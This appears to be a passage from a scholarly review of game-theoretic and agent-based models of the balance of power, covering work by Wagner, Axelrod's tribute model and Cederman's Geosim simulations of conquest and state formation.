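In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986), Wagner reached similar conclusions from a game in which states move in sequence and can redirect their forces during a war. When two states attack a third, the victim can fight one of them and leave the other unopposed. The unopposed attacker absorbs the victim's resources and approaches half of the total. The other attacker then has more to fear from its ally than from the victim, so it changes sides.

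The victim survives with whatever it has left at that moment, which depends on how fast an unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long states need to redirect their own. Wagner suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be a case in which allies couldn't let each other profit from a joint victory.

Niou and Robert Powell each pointed out to Wagner that a victim would lose less by giving resources to the unopposed attacker in advance, as C does in the example. Wagner agreed, but only if the other attacker has no chance to make a counteroffer before the transfer is complete. The two models differ on how much victims lose, and a reader can trace the difference to a single rule. This is one of the main advantages of a proof over a simulation, since nobody could do the same for the two versions of EARTH.

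Wagner showed that systems of two to five actors can be stable, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. Kaplan had required at least five because a weaker survivor might otherwise be left without an ally. In Wagner's game, that same danger protects the third state, because the weaker of two attackers can foresee it. Three is also favored by arithmetic. If none of three states has half the total resources, any two have a majority, so all three are essential. With four states, there may be one that no majority needs.

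Wagner also found that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal, and that states that can make binding agreements may be less safe as a group. Suppose A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25. If A and B could sign an enforceable treaty to divide C and never fight each other, C would not survive. C is protected because B can't trust A. William Riker's earlier theory of coalitions predicted that the smallest winning coalition would form, which in the four-state example is B and C with 55. Wagner objected that Riker had assumed coalition agreements were enforceable. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, reports that Riker's idea was very influential in the study of national politics but that few scholars applied it to relations between states.

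Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied a related model in which a group with more guns can eliminate one with fewer, after which part of the winning group can eliminate the rest. Three members are safe if none outweighs the other two, for the same reason as in Wagner's game. But if there is a fourth member of about the same strength, three can eliminate one, because they know the eliminations will stop there. Under the rule about essential states, all four should survive, because any three of four equal states form a minimal winning coalition. The results differ because Niou and Ordeshook's states can offer resources to break up a hostile coalition, while members in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model cannot trade guns for safety.

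### Growth, costs and mistakes

In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) claimed only to have found at least one abstract world, comparable to the frictionless planes of introductory physics, in which a balance of power protects every state. Their basic model leaves out growth, the cost of war and misjudgment, and adding any one of these can reverse the result for the four states.

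Growth is most dangerous to the distribution that looked safest, in which one state holds exactly half the resources. If A has 50 units and the others have 50 between them, A can conquer them all after growing by only 1 percent while they stand still, because it then has 50.5 units against their 50. If the others expect this, they should never let A reach half, and may want to attack it while they still can.

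D can survive, however, if war destroys enough of the attackers' resources. If A and B each lose a tenth of their resources in any war, as in the earlier EARTH examples, they lose 7 units by attacking D and gain only 5.

Misjudging a state's strength matters most when it holds close to half of all units. If A has 48 units but its rivals believe it has 44, they may let it take D's 5 units because they expect it to end up with 49, when it will actually have 53.

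The 1989 book adds growth, preventive war, war costs and geography to the basic theory. O'Neill notes that the book tests the theory on the European powers from 1871 to 1914.

The assumption that a bare majority always wins also does a lot of work. If the odds follow the square of each side's strength instead, A has about a 35 percent chance of beating B and C by itself and a 40 percent chance with D's help. D now has something to sell, even though it still belongs to no minimal winning coalition. (In the "pillage games" that Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) study, the modeler can choose how a coalition's power depends on its members and their wealth.)

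### When to balance, stand aside or join the stronger side

Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) models how states align when wars are costly and their outcomes uncertain. A threatened state can shift resources into defense, try to settle the dispute by bargaining, or look for allies. A potential ally can help the victim, help the attacker, or stay out, and afterward it has to bargain with whoever wins.

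In a small example, A has 50 units of strength and attacks B, which has 30, while C has 20. In the middle column of the table, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength in the fight. In the last column, the odds follow the square of strength, so two allies gain more from combining their forces.

| C's choice | A's chance of winning, simple shares | A's chance of winning, squares |
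|---|---|---|
| Stand aside | 62.5% | 73.5% |
| Join B | 50% | 50% |
| Join A | 70% | 84.5% |

With simple shares, C can lower A's chance of winning by only 12.5 percentage points, which may not justify fighting. With squares, it can lower A's chance by 23.5 points, so standing aside is less attractive. But joining A also becomes more attractive. A is the partner most likely to win, but also the one C would least like to face after the war. If C wins with B instead, it has to bargain with a weaker neighbor.

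Which consideration prevails depends on the model's parameter values, and Powell found no general tendency to balance. Like the earlier example in which C switched sides once victory became uncertain, this counts against Waltz's claim that states balance automatically. It doesn't imply that balancing is rare, because a would-be conqueror that expects C to help B may never attack, leaving no alliance to observe.

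### How much of the time one power rules

Levine and Modica (2013) point out in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* that games in which players can reward and punish one another later usually have many equilibria. A proof that states can protect themselves in equilibrium therefore doesn't establish that they will. In Levine and Modica's model, conflict selects among the equilibria, as societies with different institutions compete for land and the winners' institutions spread.

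In the simplest version of the model, two societies divide a fixed number of units of land, and in each period one of them may lose a unit to the other. The chance of a loss depends on the ratio of their strengths, using the kind of contest function that Jack Hirshleifer introduced into the economics of conflict. Outsiders protected by mountains or water add the same amount of strength to both sides. The two societies are equally likely to lose land until the ratio passes a threshold, above which the stronger one becomes much less likely to lose land. A society that has lost all its land keeps a small chance of winning some back, so hegemony is never permanent, and the useful measure is the share of time that one society holds all the land.

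In an illustrative case, 20 units of land each provide one unit of strength, and the threshold ratio is 10 to 1. Each point above the threshold halves the stronger side's chance of losing land. If outsiders have a strength of 1, a society that rules the whole map has a ratio of 21 to 1. That is 11 points above the threshold, so its chance of losing land is about 1/2,000 of what it would be at the threshold. If outsiders have a strength of 2, the ratio is 22 to 2, or 11 to 1, and the chance is only halved.

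| Outsiders' strength, relative to a ruler of the whole map | Share of time under one ruler |
|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99% |
| 7.5% | About two thirds |
| 10% | Less than a fifth |

Levine and Modica proved that this pattern is general. As the chance of disrupting a much stronger society approaches zero, the system spends nearly all its time under one ruler if outsiders are weak. That ruler is nearly always the society that gets more strength out of each unit of land. If outsiders are strong enough, the system does not tend toward hegemony. A later version of the paper adds that poor tax collection and difficulty combining forces over a large territory also favor diversity.

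They support the theory with the share of years that various regions spent under one state: 72 percent for China since 221 BC, 87 percent for ancient Egypt, and 84 percent for Persia between 550 BC and AD 651. India and post-Roman Europe are the main exceptions, and they attribute both to outsiders. By their figures, England had about 8 percent of continental Europe's population and Scandinavia about 5 percent. Central Asia had about 5 percent of India's population, and Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's.

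The historical evidence is weaker than the theorem. The count for China begins in the year of Qin's final victory, and adding the 435 years of rivalry that Hui studied would lower the share from 72 to about 60 percent. Population also seems a poor measure of outside strength, since the Mongols conquered all of China in the thirteenth century. Outsiders are also hard to distinguish from members, and Levine and Modica acknowledge that England and Scandinavia at times had interests on the continent.

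### Union by agreement

States can also disappear without conquest, as when England and Scotland became one state by treaty in 1707. *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation* (McDonald and Galambos, 2024) models this route with three polities. The first offers to merge with the second, which would gain protection but lose control of policy and pay higher taxes. The third then decides whether to attack. There are four possible outcomes: all three stay independent, the first two merge in peace, the third attacks the second without a merger, or the third attacks the union.

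Suppose the second polity spends 30 percent of its income on its own defense. The first would tax it at 45 percent after a merger, and the third would tax it at 80 percent after a conquest. Without an enemy, the second would merge only if better protection and shared technology were worth another 15 percent of its income. Now suppose the third will certainly attack the second if it stays alone, with a 60 percent chance of winning, but would not attack the union. By staying alone, the second can then expect to lose 60 percent of its income to taxes and defense, even before the damage of war, so it is better off merging and paying 45 percent.

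McDonald and Galambos generated thousands of random sets of polities, with different ideologies, populations, tax rates and war costs, and worked out the equilibrium for each. Mergers driven by the threat of war were 2.5 to 5 times as common as mergers for economic gain. This ratio can't be read as an estimate for real history, because the polities were artificial and every set included a potential attacker. A more robust finding is that the model produced too few mergers and too many wars when the second polity ignored the third in deciding whether to merge. This is a reason to distrust models that treat each pair of states separately.

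Mergers are hard to reconcile with the balance of power in the four-state example. If B and C ally against A, they have 55 units between them, but neither can safely let the other profit from A's defeat, and this distrust helps A survive. If B and C merge for protection, the distrust disappears, and nothing in the model prevents the new 55-unit state from conquering both A and D.

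## Axelrod's tribute model of how new political actors form, 1995

In *Building New Political Actors*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1995) described how a group of states could come to act as one without any of them choosing it, as a side effect of extortion. No territory changes hands in his tribute model, unlike in EARTH, where the winners of a war take land. A strong state demands payment from a neighbor, the two become loyal to each other, and the neighbor's support lets the strong state make demands farther away. Axelrod (1996), in *Tribute README*, traces the model to a working paper of November 1993.

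Game theory starts with a fixed set of players, and Axelrod wanted a model in which new ones could form. He based it on "pay or else" demands because coercion, and extortion in particular, had been central to the formation of real states, as Tilly had argued.

No state can disappear in this model, so the state system persists in every run by design. Runs can differ in how far wealth and loyalty gather around a few states, which makes it a model of hegemony.

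### Pay or fight

Ten actors stand on a circle, so each has two neighbors. Each starts with between 300 and 500 units of wealth, which serves as both money and military strength. A year has four steps:

1. The program picks three actors at random, one after another.
2. Each of them may demand tribute from a target, which at first has to be a neighbor.
3. The target pays 250 units (or all it has, if it has less) or fights. In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to 25 percent of the other side's wealth.
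4. Every actor receives a harvest of 20 units.

A demander A looks for the target T with the highest value of

(W<sub>A</sub> − W<sub>T</sub>) / W<sub>A</sub> × min(W<sub>T</sub>, 250),

where W is wealth. The fraction measures how vulnerable the target is, and the other term is what it can pay. (The paper's text has "maximum" here, but Axelrod's own code, the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site's *Tribute40.p*, takes the smaller number.) A demander with 500 units therefore prefers a neighbor with 200, who scores 120, to one with 400, who scores 50. If no possible target is weaker than the demander, it makes no demand. The target's rule is simpler: it fights if fighting would cost it less than paying.

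In the paper's example, A has 400 units of wealth and B has 300. B would lose 250 by paying tribute but only 100 by fighting, so it fights. A loses 75 in the fight. A now has 325 and B has 200, so A's lead has grown from 100 to 125. Ortiz, Cosenza and colleagues (2008) showed that every such fight multiplies the gap by 1.25, as long as neither side runs out of wealth.

A is now stronger relative to B, but it is 75 units poorer and has collected nothing. If A keeps making demands, and we ignore the harvests, two more fights leave A with 245 units and B with 50. B pays only at that point, handing over its last 50 units, which leaves A with about 100 units less than it had at the start.

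Without allies, a target that can afford the full tribute pays only a demander with at least 1,000 units. A poorer target pays once the demander has four times the target's wealth. No demander meets either condition at the start of a run, so the earliest demands always lead to fights.

### How loyalty builds up

Every actor begins fully committed to itself and not at all to anyone else. Commitment between two actors rises by 10 percentage points when one pays the other or when they fight on the same side. It falls by 10 points when they fight on opposite sides. If two actors fight, a third joins the one it is more committed to and contributes a percentage of its wealth equal to that commitment. If it is equally committed to both, it stays out.

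Force does not weaken with distance in this model. Geography matters only because alliances have to be contiguous. Actor 5 can make a demand on actor 8 only if actors 6 and 7 both take its side.

In Axelrod's first run, actor 5 first demanded tribute in year 9, from actor 4, which fought and suffered heavier losses than actor 5 did. Actor 4 paid the next year. In year 11, actor 5 got tribute from actor 3 with actor 4's support. By year 14, when actors 3 and 4 both helped it fight actor 2, actor 5 had a small alliance that had formed without negotiation.

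Wars then divide the actors into camps, because each war strengthens commitments between actors on the same side and weakens any between actors on opposing sides. Axelrod counts a set of actors as a cluster if all of them are committed to one another at 50 percent or more, which takes as few as five shared wars. In the second run, actors had only low commitments to nearby actors in year 25. By year 45 some wars involved all ten actors, and by year 50 there were two clusters with no commitments between them.

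The strongest member of a cluster lives off tribute from the others. It tends to rotate its demands, because a client that has just paid is a poorer target than one that has saved for years. In the long run it can't take more than its clients harvest, so three clients can provide at most 60 units a year. Occasionally a client escapes demands long enough to start collecting tribute from weaker members, as actor 5 did in the third run while in the same cluster as the powerful actor 7.

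### Five histories

Axelrod ran the model five times for 1,000 years each. Three actors grew rich in the first run, four in the second and two in the third. The second run had no fights after year 200, and its total wealth rose steadily. Total wealth declined moderately several times in the third run and collapsed once in the first, when a series of wars destroyed more than three quarters of it.

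That collapse began in year 911, when actor 10 made a demand on actor 9. Actor 5, by then the strongest of the ten, was only 10 percent committed to 9 but had no commitment to 10, so it joined the war on 9's side with a tenth of its wealth. Later that year 9 attacked 10, and actor 5 contributed 20 percent of its wealth. Five more wars with the same two sides followed between 915 and 918. Each war raised the commitments on both sides, which made the next one more destructive.

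The target's decision rule makes such wars more likely, because a target counts only its own losses while its allies absorb part of the damage. Consider a client with 300 units that faces an attacker with 1,200. It would lose everything by fighting alone, so it pays 250. If a patron with 3,000 units is 10 percent committed to it, the patron brings another 300 units and takes half the damage. The client now expects to lose only 150, so it fights, and the patron loses 150 as well. Weak support can therefore be worse than none, as with the lone defender in the collective-security example. A patron committed at 30 percent would have deterred the demand.

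Axelrod likened the collapse to the "imperial overstretch" that the historian Paul Kennedy saw in the decline of the Habsburgs and of Britain. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because actor 5 could not refuse to fight for a client, as those governments could if they accepted some damage to their reputation.

Axelrod's main purpose was to show that the model's rules can produce clusters, and a single run in which clusters form is sufficient to show this. His five runs are therefore enough for that purpose, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often an outcome occurs. One collapse in five runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent.

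The same caution applies to his finding that starting wealth doesn't predict success. Of the 50 actors in the five runs, 14 ended with more than 10,000 units, and half of those had started below average. But if above-average starters supplied two thirds of the successes in general, they would still make up half or fewer of a sample of 14 about 15 percent of the time. The differences in starting wealth were also tiny. An actor that started 100 units above average had a lead worth only five of the run's 1,000 harvests. Axelrod's explanation, that early wealth attracts demands and encourages an actor to pick fights, is plausible, but the result can't be extended to a state that starts with ten times its neighbors' wealth.

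The 10,000-unit threshold is low, because an actor that nobody ever attacked or taxed would have more than 20,000 units after 1,000 harvests. The other 36 actors fell below the threshold, so they ended with less than half of what they would have had in isolation.

### Whether the clusters count as actors

Axelrod set out in advance what a new political actor would have to do, drawing on how governments recognize new states. His example was the thirteen American colonies becoming the United States, though he thought the model was closer to the growth of an empire around a core, such as Rome or Moscow.

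| Criterion | What the clusters did |
|---|---|
| Little rebellion | Nobody fought the strongest member of its own cluster |
| No independent foreign policy | Rare exceptions, when a client dragged the strongest member into a war |
| The strong protect the weak | They did |
| Joint foreign policy | Members attacked and defended together |
| Recognition by others | Outsiders took the whole cluster into account |

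Some of these results follow almost directly from the program's rules. Every actor knows everyone's wealth and commitments and adds up the wealth of both alliances before making a demand, so outsiders would "recognize" a cluster even if it had existed for only one year. Once a cluster's members are committed only to one another, joint action is nearly automatic, because the rules oblige them to join each other's wars with outsiders.

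Clients did not rebel against their patron, although Axelrod points out that several could in principle have combined to do so. This is possible only while commitments are uneven. Once all members are fully committed to one another, the rest stay neutral in any quarrel between two of them, and a client alone can't make a demand on a richer actor.

That neutrality also allows clients to fight one another, and they may do so often. Minta Gómez (2024), in *Complex Behaviors in Artificial Societies*, ran the model 50 times for 1,000 years each, with 100 actors on a square grid. In the second half of these runs, 86 percent of all fights were between actors at least 50 percent committed to each other. Axelrod's test covers only fights against the strongest member, so a cluster could pass it despite this much internal war. I doubt many governments would recognize such a cluster as a state with effective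 control of its territory.

The formation of clusters is the more robust result. Ortiz and colleagues wrote their own version of the ten-actor circle and also got two clusters, of six and four actors, with no commitments between them. In the run that Minta Gómez charts in detail, 100 actors on a grid had split into two clusters by year 100, so the pattern doesn't require a circle. The two projects are not fully independent, because Cosenza co-authored one and supervised the other. In *Hierarchy and War*, a later network model in the Computational Model Library, the threat of war pushes states into hierarchies, which then change their incentives to fight.

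### Changing the rules

Axelrod also briefly reports several variations. When he extended the runs to 10,000 years, large wars still recurred and strong actors continued to rise and fall. An actor that neither gave nor received commitments did very poorly. If two neighbors began with a 10 percent commitment to each other and no other actors had any, those two became fully committed and tended to prosper. When all actors ignored wealth and always fought, two clusters formed and one ended up with nearly everything.

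Another variation raises a problem for the standard model. Axelrod gave one actor an extra rule against demanding tribute from a target that would lose less by fighting than by paying. That actor did much better than the others. When all but one actor had the rule, the one without it did worse than the rest.

Wealth and commitments are common knowledge, so an actor with this rule can always foresee a refusal. If all ten actors followed it, there would be no fights. Nobody would pay tribute until some actor passed 1,000 units, at least 25 years into the run, and after that wealth would change hands without war. Every war in the standard runs, including those that ruined actor 5, therefore began with a demand that the actor making it could have known would be refused. Axelrod never claimed that his actors were rational, and real leaders do misjudge their targets. But an actor gains by avoiding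 this mistake, so the recurrent wars might disappear in a version where actors copy whoever is doing best.

### When everyone can reach everyone

The variation most relevant to consolidation removes geography. Axelrod compared it to sea power, and it also most closely resembles rival AI systems on a shared network. In this version, a single powerful actor tended to dominate, and commitments among the actors were relatively dense. Axelrod guessed that a two-dimensional map, where actors have more than two neighbors but can't reach everyone, would produce an intermediate level of dominance.

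A single switch in the program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site lets actors both make demands on anyone and help anyone. Because these two abilities change together, the result can't show whether long-range attack or long-range assistance favors the dominant actor. Axelrod doesn't report the number of runs for this case or the leader's share of wealth.

Minta Gómez tested the same idea with 100 actors and got a different outcome. The table compares averages over the last 500 years of 50 runs on each map. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when all actors have the same wealth to nearly 1 when one actor has everything.

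| | Square grid | Everyone reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Fights per year | 7.9 | 19.6 |
| Share of fights within clusters | 86% | 90% |
| Gini index | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Total wealth | 270,000 | 1,900 |

A Gini index of 0.86 is equivalent to 14 of the 100 actors sharing all the wealth equally, and an index of 0.72 is equivalent to 28 actors doing so. Wealth was less concentrated without geography than on the grid, the opposite of what Axelrod expected. Power shifted constantly, and no actor remained dominant.

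In the last row, without geography, the 100 actors together owned less than the 2,000 units that one year's harvest adds. They were destroying wealth about as fast as it arrived, not living under an empire.

The number of actors may explain the disagreement. All demanders use the same formula, so when they can all see the whole map, they will often choose the same target. With ten actors, a state that has saved some wealth faces at most three demands a year. With 100 actors and 33 turns a year, it could face up to 33, while its harvest is still 20 units. That would make it much harder for any actor to accumulate the 1,000 units that make others pay without a fight. Differences between the two programs could also explain the disagreement. Running one program without geography for 10, 30 and 100 actors would largely settle the question. Until someone does, Axelrod's single dominant actor is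 weak evidence that easy reach leads to hegemony.

Minta Gómez also varied the harvest, in a simplified version of the grid that picks targets at random, with nearby ones more likely. At 100 units or more per year, wealth became much more equal. With no harvest, one or two actors ended up with everything. The harvest thus limits concentration, as new states do in a conquest model. A ruined actor that receives 20 units a year can afford the full tribute again after 13 years if others leave it alone, but without a harvest it never recovers.

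## Cederman's Geosim models of conquest and state formation, 1994 to 2010

Axelrod's ten actors could grow rich or poor, but all ten still existed at the end of every run. Most theories of international politics also start with a fixed list of actors. Cederman (2002), in *Endogenizing geopolitical boundaries with agent-based modeling*, called this the reification of actors, meaning that theorists treat states as permanent. He accepted that the shortcut makes sense while borders are stable. It fails when states dissolve, as they did at the end of the Cold War, and it can't explain how Europe went from about 500 political units to about twenty over the centuries.

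Geosim, the family of models that Cederman developed from 1994 onward, starts below the level of the state. Its map consists of small squares that stand for something like villages or counties. Squares can lose their independence, but they can't be split or destroyed. A state is a capital square together with the provinces it rules, and its borders move as it wins and loses provinces one at a time.

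### One period of the 2001 version

The 2001 version has a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Cederman divided each period into five phases:

1. Each square produces 10 units of resources. The capital keeps its own and taxes its provinces at a rate that falls with distance: 99 percent at two squares away, 60 percent at three, 24 percent at four and close to 20 percent beyond that.
2. Each state spreads 15 percent of its resources evenly over its borders. The other 85 percent is mobile, and the state sends it to wherever it is fighting, in proportion to the enemy force there.
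3. A state strikes back at any neighbor that attacked it and keeps fighting until the battle ends. If it is at peace on every border, it picks one neighbor at random and considers an unprovoked attack.
4. The program settles each battle by a random draw that depends on the local balance of forces. An undecided battle ends in a stalemate with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise continues in the next period.
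5. A victorious attacker takes the province it was fighting for. If that province was the loser's capital, the whole state collapses and its provinces become independent, as do any provinces that the conquest cuts off from their capital.

Both the decision to attack and the outcome of a battle depend on a threshold of 2.2 to 1, but the decision is much more sensitive to it. Cederman's formulas give these chances:

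| Local superiority | Chance of attacking the neighbor under consideration | Chance of winning in a given period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | Almost 0 | 2% |
| 2.0 to 1 | 1% | 28% |
| 2.2 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.4 to 1 | 99% | 70% |
| 3.0 to 1 | Almost 100% | 96% |

A state with a superiority of 2 to 1 almost never attacks, although it would eventually win about two battles in three and fighting destroys no resources in this version. It would win that often because an undecided battle usually goes on for another period. The threshold that Cederman set keeps it from attacking, since these states, unlike the rational ones in EARTH, don't weigh likely gains against losses.

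### How a war on one border exposes another

Attacking is risky because a state at war has less force available for its other borders. Suppose A has 100 units and two neighbors. B keeps 40 units on its border with A, and C keeps 170. For simplicity, B and C leave those forces where they are.

| Situation | A's force facing B's 40 | A's force facing C's 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| A attacks B | 92.5 | 76.3 |
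| C then attacks A | 23.7 | 76.3 |

In peacetime, the program counts A's mobile reserve of 85 units in full on both borders, on the assumption that A will face no more than one new attack at a time. A therefore has 2.3 times B's force and will probably attack if it considers attacking B. C has only 1.8 times A's force, and has about a one in 8,000 chance of attacking when it considers attacking A.

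Once A is fighting B, it can send only part of its reserve to meet C. C's superiority rises to 2.2 to 1, and its chance of attacking rises to about 65 percent. If C attacks, A has to move most of its reserve to meet this larger threat, which leaves 23.7 units against B's 40. A had a 62 percent chance of winning in each period when the war with B began, but it is now the weaker side.

C was already the strongest of the three, and it attacked because A had become vulnerable. B and C never agreed to cooperate, and neither was trying to preserve a balance of power. The rule punishes aggressors, but it can also help the leading state grow.

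### From 900 states to 66

At the start of the base run, each of the 900 squares was an independent state. Cederman gave 10 units of resources to a random 5 percent of them, about 45 states, and none to the others. By period 500, 66 states remained, averaging about 14 squares each, and none had enough local superiority to make an attack likely.

Chance can still upset this meta-stable balance, and the formula for attacks can be used to estimate how secure a border is. A state with five neighbors that stays at peace from period 500 to period 10,000 will consider attacking each neighbor about 1,900 times. If its force on the border with one neighbor is 1.7 times that neighbor's, the chance that it attacks in that time is only about 0.5 percent. At 1.9 times, the chance is about 70 percent. A modest shift in strength can therefore make an attack likely on a border that would otherwise be safe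 for thousands of periods, and a war there can expose other borders.

Cederman tuned the first phase to leave many states, so the figure of 66 is not a prediction. He set the tax rate to drop sharply at about three squares from the capital, which slowed expansion. He also kept the rate for remote provinces low, because higher rates made conquest too easy and led to one huge war across the whole system. He wanted a system that "simmers" without "boiling over". Even after tuning, he thought it was too warlike to be realistic for Europe.

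Cederman tuned the model this way because he was studying the sizes of wars, and a map with three states would have produced too few wars to measure. The base run therefore shows that a system of power-seeking territorial states can settle down with many survivors under some settings, but it isn't evidence that conquest usually leaves many states. To learn how common such settings are, someone would have to run the model across a wide range of tax rates and thresholds and report how many states were left each time.

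### The versions of 1994, 1997 and 2003

Cederman published the first version of the model in a 1994 article, *Emergent Polarity*, and developed it in his 1997 book *Emergent Actors in World Politics*, which also covered provinces that rebel against their capitals. He used the early model largely to study how defensive alliances and the strength of defense affect how many states survive. The version in *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles* (2003) was much larger.

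| | 1994 and 1997 | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Smaller than 15 by 15 | 30 by 30 | 50 by 50 |
| States at the start | One per square | One per square | 200, with several squares each |
| Resources | A random harvest, added to savings | Set by current territory | Adjust slowly toward the level current territory supports |
| Superiority needed to attack | A sharp threshold | About 2.2 to 1 | About 3 to 1 |
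| Losses in battle | – | None | 10% of the force committed |

The change in how states acquire resources affects consolidation. With random harvests, a state can become strong through luck before it has conquered anything. When resources depend on territory, a state can grow stronger only by conquest, and losing land immediately weakens it.

In the 2003 base run, the number of states rose from 200 to 205 in the first 500 periods. A few states collapsed into independent provinces, and conquest eliminated fewer states than these collapses created. The number may have stayed stable partly because states in this version were less active. A state with no fighting nearby considered an unprovoked attack in only one period in a hundred, or about five times in those 500 periods, whereas a peaceful state in the 2001 version considered one every period.

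Cederman then let better transport and administration gradually extend the reach of the capitals. At first, a capital collected about 11 percent of the revenue of a province ten squares away. By the end of the run, it could collect about 92 percent with the most advanced technology. The same improvement let states use more of their force at a distance. By period 10,500, 35 states were left, some of them very large. Small states survived mainly because they had fewer borders to defend, and in some cases the edge of the map protected them. That edge is an artifact of the grid, and it is a more complete barrier than the seas and mountains that protect some real states.

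The 2003 version did match one historical pattern. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the 1940s that the frequency of wars falls in a regular way as their size increases, a pattern called a power law. In data on wars between states from 1820 to 1997, each tenfold increase in deaths made a war of at least that size about 2.6 times less likely. The corresponding factor for European great-power wars from 1495 to 1965 is about 3.7, and the median in 15 runs of the model was about 3.5. The pattern disappeared when the model was run without the technological change, and also when states stopped going on alert because of fighting nearby.

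Reproducing the distribution of war sizes is a success for the model, since that distribution isn't built into its rules, but it only weakly supports the conquest rules. Cederman cites the geologist Donald Turcotte's observation that computer models of forest fires, which contain no states, produce similar slopes. Cederman also reported that the calibration was difficult. A model can also get the sizes of wars right and the number of surviving states wrong, because many different maps can produce the same mix of large and small wars.

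Cioffi-Revilla and Gotts (2003), in *Comparative analysis of agent-based social simulations*, compared Geosim with FEARLUS, a land-use model in which farmers who fall into debt sell their worst plots, often to neighbors. They put both in a single class of models, in which actors compete for territory on a flat surface. One difference, in how new actors enter, bears directly on persistence. Whenever a plot comes up for sale in FEARLUS, the program holds a lottery among the neighbors who can afford it and reserves one ticket for a newcomer, so new owners keep entering. The basic Geosim model does not regularly add new states.

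### Secession and national identity

In *Modeling the Co-Evolution of States and Nations*, Cederman added another source of new states by allowing provinces to rebel. He also gave each square a culture, represented by a string of eight symbols. Ten ethnic groups settled the 15 by 15 map before the first period, and squares settled by the same group had similar strings.

For the first 500 periods, culture had no political effect. Provinces kept some of their own resources and could fight their capital for independence, subject to the same kind of threshold that governed wars between states. They tended to rebel when the capital had committed its forces elsewhere. The number of states fell from 225 to seven, and those seven were still there 1,000 periods later if nothing else changed.

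In the main experiment, nationalism began at period 500, when capitals and provinces became able to found nations or join existing ones with a similar culture. Members of a nation pooled their resources and had to help one another against outsiders. When they acted for the nation, they needed a superiority of only about 1.5 to 1 to attack. Cederman described two simulated histories that began from the same map.

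In one simulation, states had no influence on the culture of their provinces, so nations spread across borders. State D went to war to free members of its nation who lived in state A, and later did the same in state B. The fighting drew D's forces away from its other borders, as in the example with three states above. Its other neighbors attacked, some of its provinces rebelled, and D disappeared. States B and F were also gone by period 1,500, which left four of the seven states. The nation that D had fought for ended up as a minority inside A.

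In the other history, capitals spread their own culture through their provinces from the beginning. Each nation then formed inside a single state, so no state had people to rescue abroad, and all seven states survived with their borders unchanged.

In the first of these histories, rebellions created some independent provinces, but they also weakened the states where they occurred, and stronger neighbors absorbed the pieces. This suggests that secession does not always slow consolidation.

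Two runs are too few to establish how often either history would occur. Cederman reports that conflict generally fell as states assimilated their provinces more strongly, but some highly assimilated systems had extremely violent histories. This happened when nationalists united two states that shared a culture, because the new state could be strong enough to upset the balance of power.

In a later version, nationalism had the opposite effect on the number of states. *Toward a non-equilibrium approach to political violence* (Cederman 2008) presented Geosim 5, which added terrain and let nationalism operate for 3,000 periods after 2,000 periods of state formation. Cederman's fitted curves imply that the typical state shrank from about 26 squares to about 19, which on a map of fixed size means roughly a third more states. In these models, nationalism can therefore speed up consolidation or reverse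 it, depending on the rules and the map.

### From indirect to direct rule

In all these versions, a capital governs every province itself. Kings of large medieval states instead used indirect rule, relying on local lords who collected taxes, kept a share and often resisted demands they disliked. Under direct rule, the center sends its own officials. Cederman and Girardin modeled the change from indirect to direct rule in *Growing Sovereignty* (2005; journal version 2010). They call the removal of a lord "organizational bypass". Louis XIII of France, for example, built fortresses on the frontiers and demolished those in the interior.

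They first worked out the logic for a state that lies along a line. Suppose four provinces lie on one side of the capital, each produces one unit of income, and the tax rate is 50 percent. Under direct rule, each province pays half its income directly to the capital. Under the most indirect form of rule, the farthest province pays half its income to the next one, which pays half of its own income plus what it received to the one after that, and so on until the payments reach the capital.

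| How distance affects taxation | Capital's revenue, direct rule | Capital's revenue, indirect rule |
|---|---|---|
| No loss up to one square, nothing beyond | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| No loss up to two squares, nothing beyond | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| No loss up to four squares, nothing beyond | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| A 20% loss for every square | 1.18 | 0.65 |

A ruler who can reach only one square needs the lords, even though they keep much of the money, but one who can reach two squares is better off without them. At any tax rate k, direct rule always brings in more once the ruler's reach exceeds 1/(1 − k) squares. At a tax rate of 90 percent, lords pass on nearly everything they collect, so a ruler may do better with them up to a reach of ten squares.

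The last row of the table shows an exception that Cederman and Girardin proved in general. If revenue loses the same percentage with each square it travels, money from a province four squares away shrinks by the same amount whether it moves in one trip or four. Using lords saves nothing on distance, and each lord takes a cut, so direct rule always brings the ruler more than feudal rule. Indirect rule can bring in more only if the ruler's ability to collect revenue drops fairly abruptly at some distance.

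### The simulation of direct rule

Cederman and Girardin then built an agent-based model called OrgForms, with 200 states on a 30 by 30 grid. A state that is strong enough conquers a weaker neighbor whole, with no risk or losses. (The printed rule requires a share of the two states' combined resources greater than 2.5, which is impossible, so they presumably meant a ratio of 2.5 to 1.) The conqueror places the victim wherever in its hierarchy this brings in the most revenue, often under an existing province. A capital can later bypass an intermediary if it has the same superiority over that intermediary and the flatter state would yield more revenue.

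Over 1,000 periods, the distance at which a ruler could still collect half the normal tax rose from 3 squares to 10. In the sample run, conquest quickly built deep hierarchies, which at one point had 11 levels. They collapsed around period 600, and by period 1,000 every state ruled all its provinces directly. Thirty runs with different starting maps followed the same course, with indirect rule peaking soon after period 100 and practically vanishing by period 1,000. When the tax a ruler could collect instead fell by a fixed percentage with each square of distance, indirect rule never covered more than a quarter of the map.

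The eventual flattening isn't very surprising, because the rules let capitals remove intermediaries whenever they are strong enough and would benefit, and longer reach makes removal beneficial more often. The emergence of deep hierarchies is more informative, because Cederman and Girardin started with flat states and included no rule requiring any of them to become feudal. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the model's trends against historical data.

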